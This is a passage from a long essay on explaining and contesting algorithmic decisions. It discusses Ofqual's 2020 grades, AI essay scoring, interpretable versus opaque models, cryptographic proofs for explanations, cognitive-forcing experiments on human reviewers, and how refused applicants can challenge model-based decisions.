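The school had 35 pupils in the subject, and 47.5% of 35 is about 17. The pupil the teachers ranked 17th therefore got a B and the one ranked 18th got a C, subject to a final national adjustment that could move pupils near a boundary.

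Suppose the 18th pupil asks why she got a C. The school can give her a complete and accurate explanation, but none of it concerns an essay she wrote or a question she answered. Her own earlier results entered the formula only as part of the group's. By the same arithmetic, she would have got a B if three more pupils at her school had got at least a B between 2017 and 2019, which is a true counterfactual explanation but not one she can act on.

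Ofqual had a good justification for the system as a whole. Teachers in some schools had been more generous than in others, and accepting all their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%. Its defence of individual grades was less convincing. The day before the results, Ofqual assured pupils in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, either wholly or combined with statistics. The formula did use teachers' rankings of their pupils, but in larger groups it did not use the grades teachers had submitted, and most pupils would have taken "judgements" to mean those grades.

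Ofqual had conceded a week earlier, in *Fairness in awarding* (2020), that no model could determine how an individual would have performed. It said pupils could not appeal against their school's judgement because nobody was better placed than their teachers to judge them. They could ask the school to check for errors in what it had submitted, and the school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide. Ofqual also told the data protection regulator that the process involved no automated decision-making. In *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought this was hard to reconcile with Ofqual's own privacy assessment.

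After a public outcry, pupils received the higher of their calculated grade and the grade their school had submitted. In a statement to MPs that September, Ofqual (2020) argued that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, because pupils had no chance to affect the result by showing what they could do. Ofqual had an interest in blaming the task rather than its own formula, but similar models also failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* adds that there was little human review of individual results beforehand, although complaints about pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions were foreseeable.

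It is hard to separate anger about the lack of reasons from anger about lower grades, since few people complain about a grade that is too high. Many pupils are also disappointed in an ordinary year, but they can at least connect the grade with an exam they sat.

### Software that reads essays

Admissions offices now also use AI to score essays, the most personal part of an application. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each of an applicant's four short essays. For its 2025–26 admissions round, it replaced one of them with a language model. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the university's scoring rubric. Virginia Tech (2025) describes the model's role as confirming the human score. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. Admissions staff make the final decisions.

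The university had received 57,622 applications the year before, each with four essays, for a total of about 230,000 essays. A person takes an average of two minutes to read an essay, so reading them all once would take nearly 7,700 hours. Top Tier Admissions' *Colleges Are Changing How They Read Essays Because of AI* reports that the software can process 250,000 essays in under an hour.

This arrangement relies less on the model than GRADE's did. A person reads every essay in full, and if that reader and the model disagree, another person reads it too. At Texas, a reviewer who disagreed with the model had to do extra work. If the first reader scores the essay without seeing the model's score, each score is a check on the other. The check is weaker when the model and the staff share a preference. A model trained on essays the university had already scored may give higher scores to the same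 polished style the staff favour, and the two scores will then agree even if that preference is unfair.

Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) tells applicants that one person and one AI-supported model will review each essay, and explains why. It doesn't tell a rejected applicant what score her essays received or whether they affected the decision. Applicants didn't learn this when two people read the essays, either.

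Other universities may be less forthcoming. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune that several colleges had asked him about the technology but were wary of a backlash and waiting to see how people reacted. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used software since 2019 to rate the grammar and writing in application essays from one to four, according to Top Tier Admissions, a consultancy for applicants.

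A model could also sort whole applications before anyone reads them. American colleges have long used standardised test scores to divide large pools of applicants into groups for review, but many no longer require the tests. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims explore replacing the scores with a learned model that draws on many parts of the application, which could account for strengths that a test misses. But applicants may never see a score like GRADE's, whereas they know their test scores and can retake the test.

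## Is an accurate model enough when no true reason can be given?

A university can seldom prove that its admissions model picks the right people, because there is no agreed list of who they were, but other organisations can check a model against results. Suppose careful tests showed that the city's housing model was right 95% of the time, but it was too complicated for anyone to reliably say why it had refused a particular applicant. Some philosophers would let the city use it because of the tests. Others want the city to build a model that people can understand, or to justify its refusals on separate grounds. A third group thinks the city owes applicants the actual reason, even if that means less accurate decisions.

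### Trusting a tested model

Medicine provides the best argument for relying on tests. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Convincing explanations, however, have badly misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. If doctors had been allowed to use only treatments they could explain, they could still have performed this surgery but could not have prescribed paracetamol.

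*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) connects this attitude to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In a standard example, an expert birdwatcher and a novice both correctly identify a rare bird. Only the expert's belief is justified, because the novice was guessing, and it is justified even if she can't describe how she recognised the bird. In the same way, someone can be justified in believing the output of a well-tested model that nobody can explain.

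The process has to be reliable in the conditions where people use it. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they sometimes land in pools of oil and get stuck. Models also fail on unfamiliar cases, and Smart and colleagues want organisations to keep checking that a model still suits the population it serves. A good average can also hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. A model that is right about 95% of one group of 900 applicants and 45% of another group of 100 is right 90% of the time overall.

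A model's reliability also extends only to the question it was tested on. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk may have predicted quite accurately who would die under the usual treatment, which for those patients was intensive care. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who could safely go home. That distinction is a fair defence of the model, but it depends on someone noticing that the two questions differ. Researchers noticed here because a readable model trained on the same data had learned the pattern as an explicit rule.

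Smart and colleagues' main objection is that a model's reliability can justify believing its output but cannot justify what an organisation does to a person because of it. A prisoner given a high risk score, for example, cannot get the model to take extenuating circumstances into account. They argue that a decision is morally justified only if it can be challenged and somebody is accountable for it, so organisations need a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

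They are right that the prisoner needs such procedures, but he would need them just as much if the model were a printed table of points, which can't take extenuating circumstances into account either. He needs an official who will hear new evidence and can overrule the score. Ben can do that in the housing office without an explanation of the model, because he works out the entitlement himself. The applicant does need to know what information the city used, or she can't point out that the tax register lists an income she never had. The city can show her all forty facts even if it can't explain how the model combined them.

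Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that explanation programs are presented as giving the actual reasons for a decision, which people could use to plan, to review the decision or to decide whom to blame. People instead get one of many possible accounts, which a separate procedure composes after the decision and which may not describe what produced it. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

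This criticism applies to a letter that presents the weights of a LIME surrogate as the bank's reasons, but not to every post-hoc explanation. If the city reruns its model and reports that average values for two facts would have lowered the score to 0.55, it is making a true statement and not presenting it as anything else. Babic and Cohen conclude that organisations should consider readable models and be open about how much accuracy they lose by using them.

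### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be identical to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones. Rudin therefore concludes that organisations making high-stakes decisions should start with a model people can understand without a separate explanation.

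Rudin thinks the definition of "readable" depends on the field. For data in tables, a readable model often uses few inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In other fields, it might be a model whose score can only rise as a certain input rises, or one that compares a new case with old ones.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, typed in by hand. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. If the model were three printed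 rules, they could see the omission at once.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with several colleagues, says that most methods perform about equally well on data in tables. When she worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Many people nonetheless assume that readable models must be less accurate. As an example, Rudin reproduces a diagram from DARPA, the American military research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units and isn't based on data.

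Later comparisons support a weaker version of that claim. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network built from features that people can interpret. It matched every opaque model in the paper's main comparison on two datasets, but did slightly worse on another than XGBoost and random forests, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. It also beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets, so accuracy depends on which readable model one picks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, the type Amsterdam used, and programs that search for a short formula were generally the best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to keep the model very small took much longer to train.

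Opaque models have improved as well. *TabTune* (2025) tested large neural networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to new ones. They averaged 85–88% accuracy, compared with 83–86% for XGBoost and similar methods. A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still be 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the best opaque one. Over 10,000 benefit claims, that would mean 200 to 400 more mistakes. Whether the city should accept them depends partly on how many mistakes officials and applicants would catch by reading the model, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

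The loss of accuracy is likely to be greater when inputs affect one another in complicated ways. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that models which only add up a contribution from each input lose accuracy on such data. Suppose either of two drugs brings a patient's blood pressure down to a safe level, but both together bring it down too far. A system that gives points for each drug and calls the patient safe above a certain total can't represent this, because if each drug gets enough points alone, the two together get more than enough. A developer can add a special term for the pair, but with hundreds of inputs that interact in threes and fours, the list of special terms would soon be too long for anyone to read.

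Readable models are harder still to build for images and text. Rudin and her colleagues cite readable methods for image recognition that did not lose accuracy on standard tests. Babic and colleagues, who favour readable models where they work, doubt that developers can extend them to the largest models or to much image and text data. No short list of rules can do what a large language model does. As Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

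Leonelli proposes limiting the language model to reading an applicant's documents and filling in a fixed list of facts, such as income, residency and employment. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how such facts affect each other's probabilities, would then work out the likely entitlement. Experts would draw up the network beforehand, and applicants could challenge any part of it. If the facts didn't fit together, the system would have the language model process the documents again. The design is still a proposal, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's categories is an unsolved problem. It would at least let people check the opaque step, because an official can compare "income: €1,400" with the payslip.

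The reasons behind a readable model's decisions can still be bad. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, public formula for allocating donated organs that is fair in every way except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. Rudin might answer that readability is useful because people would see the rule about the car and object to it. That works when a rule is this obviously bad, but Amsterdam's data scientists could read their welfare model too, and only a trial on real applications showed how badly it performed.

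### Justifying the decision instead

Perhaps applicants don't need to know how the model works. Górski thinks that a lender who sends a customer the output of an explanation program is engaging in "regulatory fiction", because it satisfies the rules on paper but gives the customer nothing to act on. He compares the lender to a judge, who may well agree with an expert witness but can't justify a verdict just by saying that the expert decided it. A lender should likewise state the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how they lead to a refusal, so that the customer can dispute any of these.

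Babic and colleagues argue more broadly that explanation programs are supposed to provide motivating reasons, which nobody can get from an opaque model. They say organisations should instead give normative reasons, which show that the decision is right. Similarly, an American appeals court usually asks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and if somebody can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms.

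This seems to permit rationalisation. The city's letter about the missing payslip gives a normative reason and cites the rules, but leaves out the score. Babic and colleagues admit that organisations can produce false justifications, and that some may want them only to keep people quiet. They still think a duty to justify decisions would restrain organisations, because others could examine the justifications. But examining the city's letter would show only that a payslip was missing and that the rules permit a refusal.

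Comparing files reveals the letter's weakness. Suppose 100 claims lack a payslip, and the city refuses the 15 with high scores and pays the other 85. The missing payslip might justify any one of the 15 refusals, but it can't justify treating those 15 people differently from the other 85, whose payslips are also missing. To justify the difference, the city would have to defend its use of the score.

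Babic and colleagues' own example works on this larger scale. During a flu outbreak, a hospital says that it treats the sickest patients first. Outsiders can check whether it did. If it refused Black patients four times as often as white patients, they can ask whether the white patients were sicker or whether the hospital's test missed illness in Black patients. If the hospital then announced that it was treating the poorest patients first, it would have to explain the change. A justification like this can fail because it covers every patient and the hospital committed itself to it, whereas a reason found afterwards for a single refusal will almost certainly fit.

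So justifying a policy is not rationalisation, but the case for justifying a single letter is much weaker. Górski's version is more at risk of rationalisation. He suggests that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications from the case file and the output of an explanation program, with a set of logical rules to reduce errors. The rules could stop a model from inventing a missing payslip, but it could still choose the payslip from everything in the file because the answer was already "refuse". Babic and colleagues want people to do the moral reasoning, which avoids automated excuses, but people can still write excuses themselves, as Anna does.

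The comparison with appeals courts also has a limit, which Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote. If someone showed that the trial judge had taken a bribe, the appeals court would care about the real motive, however good the written opinion was. A model that relied on a proxy for race would be similar. Nobody could rule out such a proxy by reading the justification, so even people who care only about normative reasons need a way to investigate causes.

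### Owing people the actual reason

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi think the actual reason matters even when knowing it would change nothing, because giving someone a reason treats her as a person who can understand and judge it. They imagine an official who refuses a woman's claim and won't say why, but explains only who appointed her, which laws govern her work and what she does to avoid bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but the woman has still learned nothing about why the state refused her claim. They think an agency does much the same when it describes how it built and tested an opaque model.

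They also reject the argument that human minds are just as opaque. People want to know what the official considered, not her brain chemistry, which would not count for or against the refusal. Sarid and Ben-Zvi believe that officials can generally report what they considered, and American and English courts ask them to, as in the census case. Sarid and Ben-Zvi treat mistaken reports as exceptions, which is too optimistic given how confidently Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that position had affected their choice. But as Peters pointed out, an official who misreports her reasons has at least given a reason that others can hold her to.

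It is less clear what a respectful agency should say. The three addresses caused the high score, but nobody weighed them as a reason. An official who followed the score would describe his reasoning truthfully by saying that the model gave the claim 0.81 and that a certain share of claims with such scores turn out to be invalid. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would call this a *second-order reason*, one that supports relying on a judgement without showing why the judgement is correct, and they don't think it is enough. Giving it is still more respectful than sending the letter about the payslip, because the applicant learns what happened and can object that a statistic about other people doesn't prove anything about her.

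Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not want to ban opaque models, and they accept that greater accuracy may often be worth the loss, provided that agencies recognise it as a loss. They worry more about the combined effect of many such losses. If models help decide who gets benefits, bail and visas, people may come to see government as a force that nobody can understand. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea that modern societies "disenchanted" the world by making it explicable in principle, and fear that opaque models could reverse this. They present this as a danger rather than a forecast, and give no evidence that it has begun.

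Smart and colleagues cite the law professor Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas among those who want organisations to explain the choices behind a system as well as its calculations. In the housing case, somebody chose to predict invalid claims instead of, say, families at risk of eviction. Somebody also chose the training data and set the threshold at 0.70. The city can explain and defend these choices even if the model is opaque, and changing one of them might help more applicants than any explanation of a single score.

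Sarid and Ben-Zvi's imaginary official gives only neutral facts about procedure, so she does not refute this, although she seems to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi define information about a system's design just as narrowly, to cover things like the dataset and the type of algorithm. A city that defended its threshold would have to say how many valid claims it was prepared to refuse in order to stop one invalid claim. That is a real reason, and a refused applicant could argue with it, but it would not tell her whether her own claim was valid.

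### A forecast of death and a place in the queue

Babic and colleagues begin with two medical cases, both loosely based on real systems. In one, a model predicts when a patient will die. The real system is a Stanford University neural network that uses health records to predict whether someone will die within 3 to 12 months. In the other, an opaque model decides who gets a donated organ.

Reliability matters a lot in the first case, because time will show whether the forecasts were right. If the model is reliable, about 800 of every 1,000 patients it gives an 80% chance of dying within the year will die. A doctor could reasonably use such a forecast to decide when to offer a conversation about palliative care, which the patient can decline. Using it to decide when to stop treatment would be much riskier, since patients might then die because of the forecast and make the model look more accurate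 than it was. A readable model might reveal other problems like the one with asthma. But neither accuracy nor an explanation settles whether a patient wants to hear the forecast, which Babic and colleagues rightly treat as a separate moral question. If she does and asks why, her doctor can say that a program with a good record rated her as high risk, and then describe what he sees in her condition.

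No later event can show that the right person got a kidney. Suppose a hospital ranks patients by

score = expected years of life gained + w × years spent waiting

where w is the number of years of life that a year of waiting is worth. Alan has waited six years and would gain five years of life. Beth has waited one year and would gain twelve. Alan scores 5 + 6w and Beth scores 12 + w, so Beth gets the kidney if w is below 1.4 and Alan gets it if w is above 1.4. Doctors can test the predictions of five and twelve years against what happens to similar patients. No test can tell them what w should be. Somebody has to choose it and defend the choice, as Babic and colleagues and Selbst and Barocas would both insist. Rudin's advice is also easy to follow for this part, because the formula fits on one line.

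Babic and colleagues give an extreme example of a queue that would be hard to defend: fifty older white patients in poor health, followed by fifty young, healthy Black patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The researchers suggest that even this order might be justifiable if the hospital had drawn it at random, although they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. But a fair draw would produce this exact division only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would have strong reason to think that the hospital hadn't held one. The justification depends on how the hospital actually set the order, so Tom can't judge it without knowing what determined his place.

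Alan is in a better position than Tom, because the hospital can show him the formula and the numbers it used. If w is 1, Beth beats him by 13 to 11. He may accept that and still ask why the model predicts that he will gain only five years. The hospital could tell him how accurate its predictions usually are, which would satisfy a reliabilist but not Sarid and Ben-Zvi. Alan also has a practical reason to want an explanation. If another, equally accurate model predicted that he would gain eight years, he would beat Beth by 14 to 13 and get the kidney.

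## How can stated reasons be kept from being fitted to the outcome?

Alan can reasonably accept losing the kidney by 13 to 11 if the hospital chose its formula and prediction model before it knew who would win. Someone who sees the candidates before choosing can look for a value of w that favours Beth, or for an equally accurate model that does. After refusing somebody, a lender can similarly try several explanation programs and send her the result it likes best. The simplest protection is to make these choices before the outcome is known and record them.

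### Fixing the explanation in advance

Before scoring its first application, a lender can record which explanation program, settings and comparison population it will use, and leave a dated copy with an auditor. It could then no longer tell one woman that she was refused mainly for her income and another with an identical file that the main reason was a past default. But a choice made in advance can still be self-serving. If the lender chooses to compare refused women only with other women, every refusal letter will give sex a contribution of zero. The auditor therefore has to examine the choice itself as well as its date.

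If the lender won't show its model to an auditor, cryptography can replace part of the audit. The lender can publish a *commitment*, a short string computed from a secret such as the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the lender cannot later find other weights that match it. The lender can then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove a statement about the committed weights without revealing them.

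*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combined the two for LIME. The bank first commits to its model's weights, and either publishes LIME's settings or commits to those too. A customer who submits her details gets back a decision, an explanation and a proof that her computer can check. If the proof is valid, the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, so it cannot have used one model for its decisions and a more presentable one for its explanations.

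The system also stops the bank from running LIME repeatedly and picking a convenient list of reasons. The bank first commits to a random number, the customer then sends another, and their sum determines which altered copies of her file LIME uses, so neither side can control the selection.

Checking a proof took at most 0.12 seconds with standard LIME and a neural network, but producing one took up to a minute and a half on a large server. The networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had only five or six trees, whereas Rotterdam's model had 500. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that such proofs would take orders of magnitude more computing than is practical for the largest AI models, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

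Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank could train the model itself to decide unfairly while producing harmless explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Ruling this out takes a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost. It shows that the owner has a dataset from which the stated program trains the committed model. But the dataset stays secret, so a customer still can't see whether it was accurate or fair.

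Neither kind of proof shows that LIME describes the model well or that the bank has the right facts about the customer. For a city, a dated file and an auditor who can rerun the model would reveal more and cost less. The cryptography is worth the expense mainly where an organisation has a good reason to keep its model secret from everyone.

### Judging the case before seeing the answer

An official can also commit himself by recording his judgement before he sees the score, in a form he can't edit afterwards. If he writes "refuse, payslip missing" and then sees the 0.81, his letter about the payslip is faithful, because he had already decided to refuse on that ground alone. If he writes "grant" but refuses after seeing the score, the record shows what changed his mind, and a letter that mentions only the payslip misstates his reason. The city gets this evidence even if the official's decisions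 don't improve.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether decisions improve. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but they designed it to be wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it, three methods the researchers call *cognitive forcing*. The table covers the first half of the task, identifying the ingredient to remove.

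| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people did even better on those questions without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people somewhat worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, down from 72%). By the rule in the first section, a participant's agreement multiplied the odds that the AI was right by about 1.1 without forcing and 1.4 with it, far below Ben's 4.75. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they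 liked and trusted less.

Professionals were more stubborn in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), where 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment with the image, and the rest recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. To the researchers' surprise, judging first took no more time overall.

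The AI was more accurate than these radiologists, so they lost accuracy by ignoring it. But those who saw its output from the start gained only slightly, because they copied its mistakes too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave answers that differed from an AI's in 206 cases. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after adjusting for whether they or the AI had been right. Tetlock's participants likewise defended positions they had already taken. An official who has already written "grant" may therefore stick to that decision against a correct score, which would keep his reasons his own but may make the decision worse.

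Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice seems to matter most when people are in a hurry. In Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, participants solved logic puzzles by prescribing medicines to sick aliens. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those under time pressure who saw the AI's advice first were quicker than in the other conditions and followed more of its wrong advice. The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure. In the other experiment, people who had worked against a timer behaved much the same after it was removed. A housing office with a backlog therefore has the most to gain from making officials judge first, though it will also be the most tempted to save time by showing them the score straight away.

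Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three versions of it failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* mentions research suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse. A city would have to test how its own officials respond, and could start by hiding the score on a random tenth of the files and comparing refusal rates with the rest. This would also show how much the score influences decisions.

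### Planting wrong answers

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to give him wrong answers on purpose. The city takes closed files whose correct outcome it has carefully established, changes the names, attaches the wrong answer and adds them to the queue. A supervisor stops the resulting letters before they go out. Ben upholds 20% of these wrong answers and Anna upholds 95%, a difference that neither their letters nor their agreement with the model would reveal.

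A handful of planted files is too few to estimate how often an official upholds them. If Ben upholds 4 of 20, his true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. If he upholds 20 of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. A small office would do better to pool the results of all its officials.

The city can also give two officials copies of the same file, one marked "refuse" and the other "approve", and count over many such pairs how often both officials endorse the answer they were shown and find convincing reasons for it. This tests directly for rationalisation, because when both do, the same process has supported opposite outcomes equally readily. Nobody has to agree on which outcome is correct, so a university could use the test on admissions files.

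Planted errors have to resemble the ones the model makes. An official will probably spot an income with an extra zero, but not an income that is wrong in the tax register he uses to check it. A test full of easy mistakes would make Anna look like Ben. Planting errors also takes working time, and staff may resent being tricked. But knowing that some answers are planted gives an official a reason to keep looking, which he otherwise lacks when the model is right 94% of the time.

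Several experiments described earlier, such as Skitka's flying task, worked this way. Airports routinely do something similar. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether screeners notice them, although screeners search the images themselves rather than review a model's answers. It is hard to tell how many benefits agencies or insurers test their reviewers, because they could do so without announcing it.

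Appeal and reversal rates are easier to publish, and those for Medicare Advantage plans are already public. Breaking them down by the reason given in the letter would be more useful than publishing only overall rates, which reveal little when so few people appeal. Suppose a city reverses 15% of the appealed refusals that cited income and 70% of those that cited missing documents. Officials may be citing missing documents whenever they need a reason. The difference could also be innocent, since an applicant can supply a missing payslip on appeal but can't change what she earned. Re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, as the American inspector general did, would help show which explanation is right.

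### Grounds for reversing a decision

These safeguards all depend on the organisation or its auditor. The refused applicant has only her letter and any explanation that comes with it. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations will not get a decision reversed. They distinguish *recourse*, which helps someone who accepts a refusal to do better next time, from *contestability*, which helps someone who thinks the refusal was wrong, and research on explanations has mostly served recourse.

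Their main example comes from data on German borrowers. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person if the loan had been 38 larger. Common sense suggests that asking for more money shouldn't help, so the tree must be wrong about one of the two requests, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. Perhaps the tree should have refused both, in which case its mistake was accepting the hypothetical larger request, and the real applicant has no grounds for complaint.

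Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for explanations that list conditions sufficient for the decision. Even when the reader's common sense is right, a clash with the explanation shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case. Most models err somewhere, so a bank can admit this and still uphold the refusal. The German applicant would have had a better complaint about the model as a whole. It was 68% accurate on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so a bank that approved everybody would have been right slightly more often.

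One proposal describes three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and refuses Carla because its model estimates hers at 74%.

Carla might show that equally good models disagree about her. The bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary details, and 38 of them would approve her. Depending on whether her data warrant approval or refusal, either 62 or 38 of the models are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random has at least a 38% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to receive this figure, the smaller of the two shares.

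However, the figure could mislead her, because it is not the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse her. If 90 of the 100 models would approve her and the bank happens to use one of the ten that refuse, the figure falls to 10%, even though her case is now much stronger. The bank should tell her how many models would approve her. Even if the other models agreed with the bank's, the decision could still be wrong, since models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

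Carla might instead show that the bank's data are wrong. Its file lists debts of €18,000, but she paid off €12,000 last year and has the receipt. With her debts corrected to €6,000, the model puts her chance of repaying at 86%. The bank can then uphold the refusal only by rejecting its own model's estimate. This is the strongest of the three grounds and the easiest to check, if Carla can see her file and have the bank run the model again.

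An ordinary counterfactual would reveal an error in someone's record only by luck. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She would discover the error if the bank told her what ratio it required and she saw that hers was already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Showing her the record is simpler and more reliable.

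Third, the bank may have ignored decisive evidence. Carla has a signed contract for a permanent job, which the model does not use. Suppose that 740 of 1,000 applicants with the same recorded facts as hers repay.

| | Applicants | Repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a signed contract | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Without one | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |

The refusal was correct on the facts the bank had recorded, but it is wrong once the bank considers the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds when the threshold is 50%. With a threshold of 80%, the expected number can rise, though not if each default is counted as four wrongful refusals.

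In practice the bank won't have the figures in the table, because nobody recorded who had a contract. So Carla has to argue that her contract makes enough of a difference, and somebody at the bank has to weigh her argument. She also chooses what to submit, so the bank may reasonably ask whether anything else has changed, such as a new debt.

All three grounds rest on the bank's own wish to lend to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations have other interests, and that their proposals could be expensive and expose trade secrets. They reply that an organisation that can't support challenges to its decisions perhaps should not automate them. They also leave aside ethical objections, including discrimination, for which counterfactuals are more useful.

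### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual chosen by the organisation is seldom enough. They propose letting the applicant put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model herself, with help from a case worker who knows the system. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs, but their standard of success is different. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review. The German applicant's counterfactual might meet that standard, since a refusal that an extra 38 would have reversed surely deserves review.

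Discrimination is the clearest case for their proposal. If changing only an applicant's race turns a rejection into a job interview, Huang and Grote consider that sufficient grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if some smaller change, such as another year of experience, would have had the same effect. But an applicant may need many questions to find such a case. A model might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, and accept her only if she were a white man. With five yes/no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to try (2⁵ − 1). The organisation can't allow unlimited questions, because with enough answers somebody could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

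Applicants therefore have to choose their questions well, and the case worker's main purpose is to help them do so. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He knew his medical history but may not have suspected that it had affected his test results. A case worker who had seen similar complaints could have told him to ask what would have happened with a different test score.

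Sometimes the answer only points to better evidence. In another of their examples, a hospital's model rates a man named Yaojun as at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not do so if he weren't vegan. The pattern makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but he can learn from it which medical record to send in. That record is the kind of neglected evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think should overturn a decision.

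Case workers cost money, and applicants who learn how the model works may adjust their applications to suit it. Huang and Grote worry that such adjustments would favour people who are already well placed, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. Organisations may also resist. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) cites research on dozens of disputes in which operators denied responsibility, withheld information or stalled. He recommends that people challenge decisions in groups, which have more resources and can sustain pressure for longer. A group could also divide the 31 combinations among its members, though each answer would concern a different person's file.

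Huang and Grote consider only decisions that a machine makes alone. In the housing office, the applicant could learn from one question that the missing payslip had not affected her score, but the official could still say that he would have refused her because of it anyway. She could test that claim if the city had required him to write down his judgement before he saw the score.
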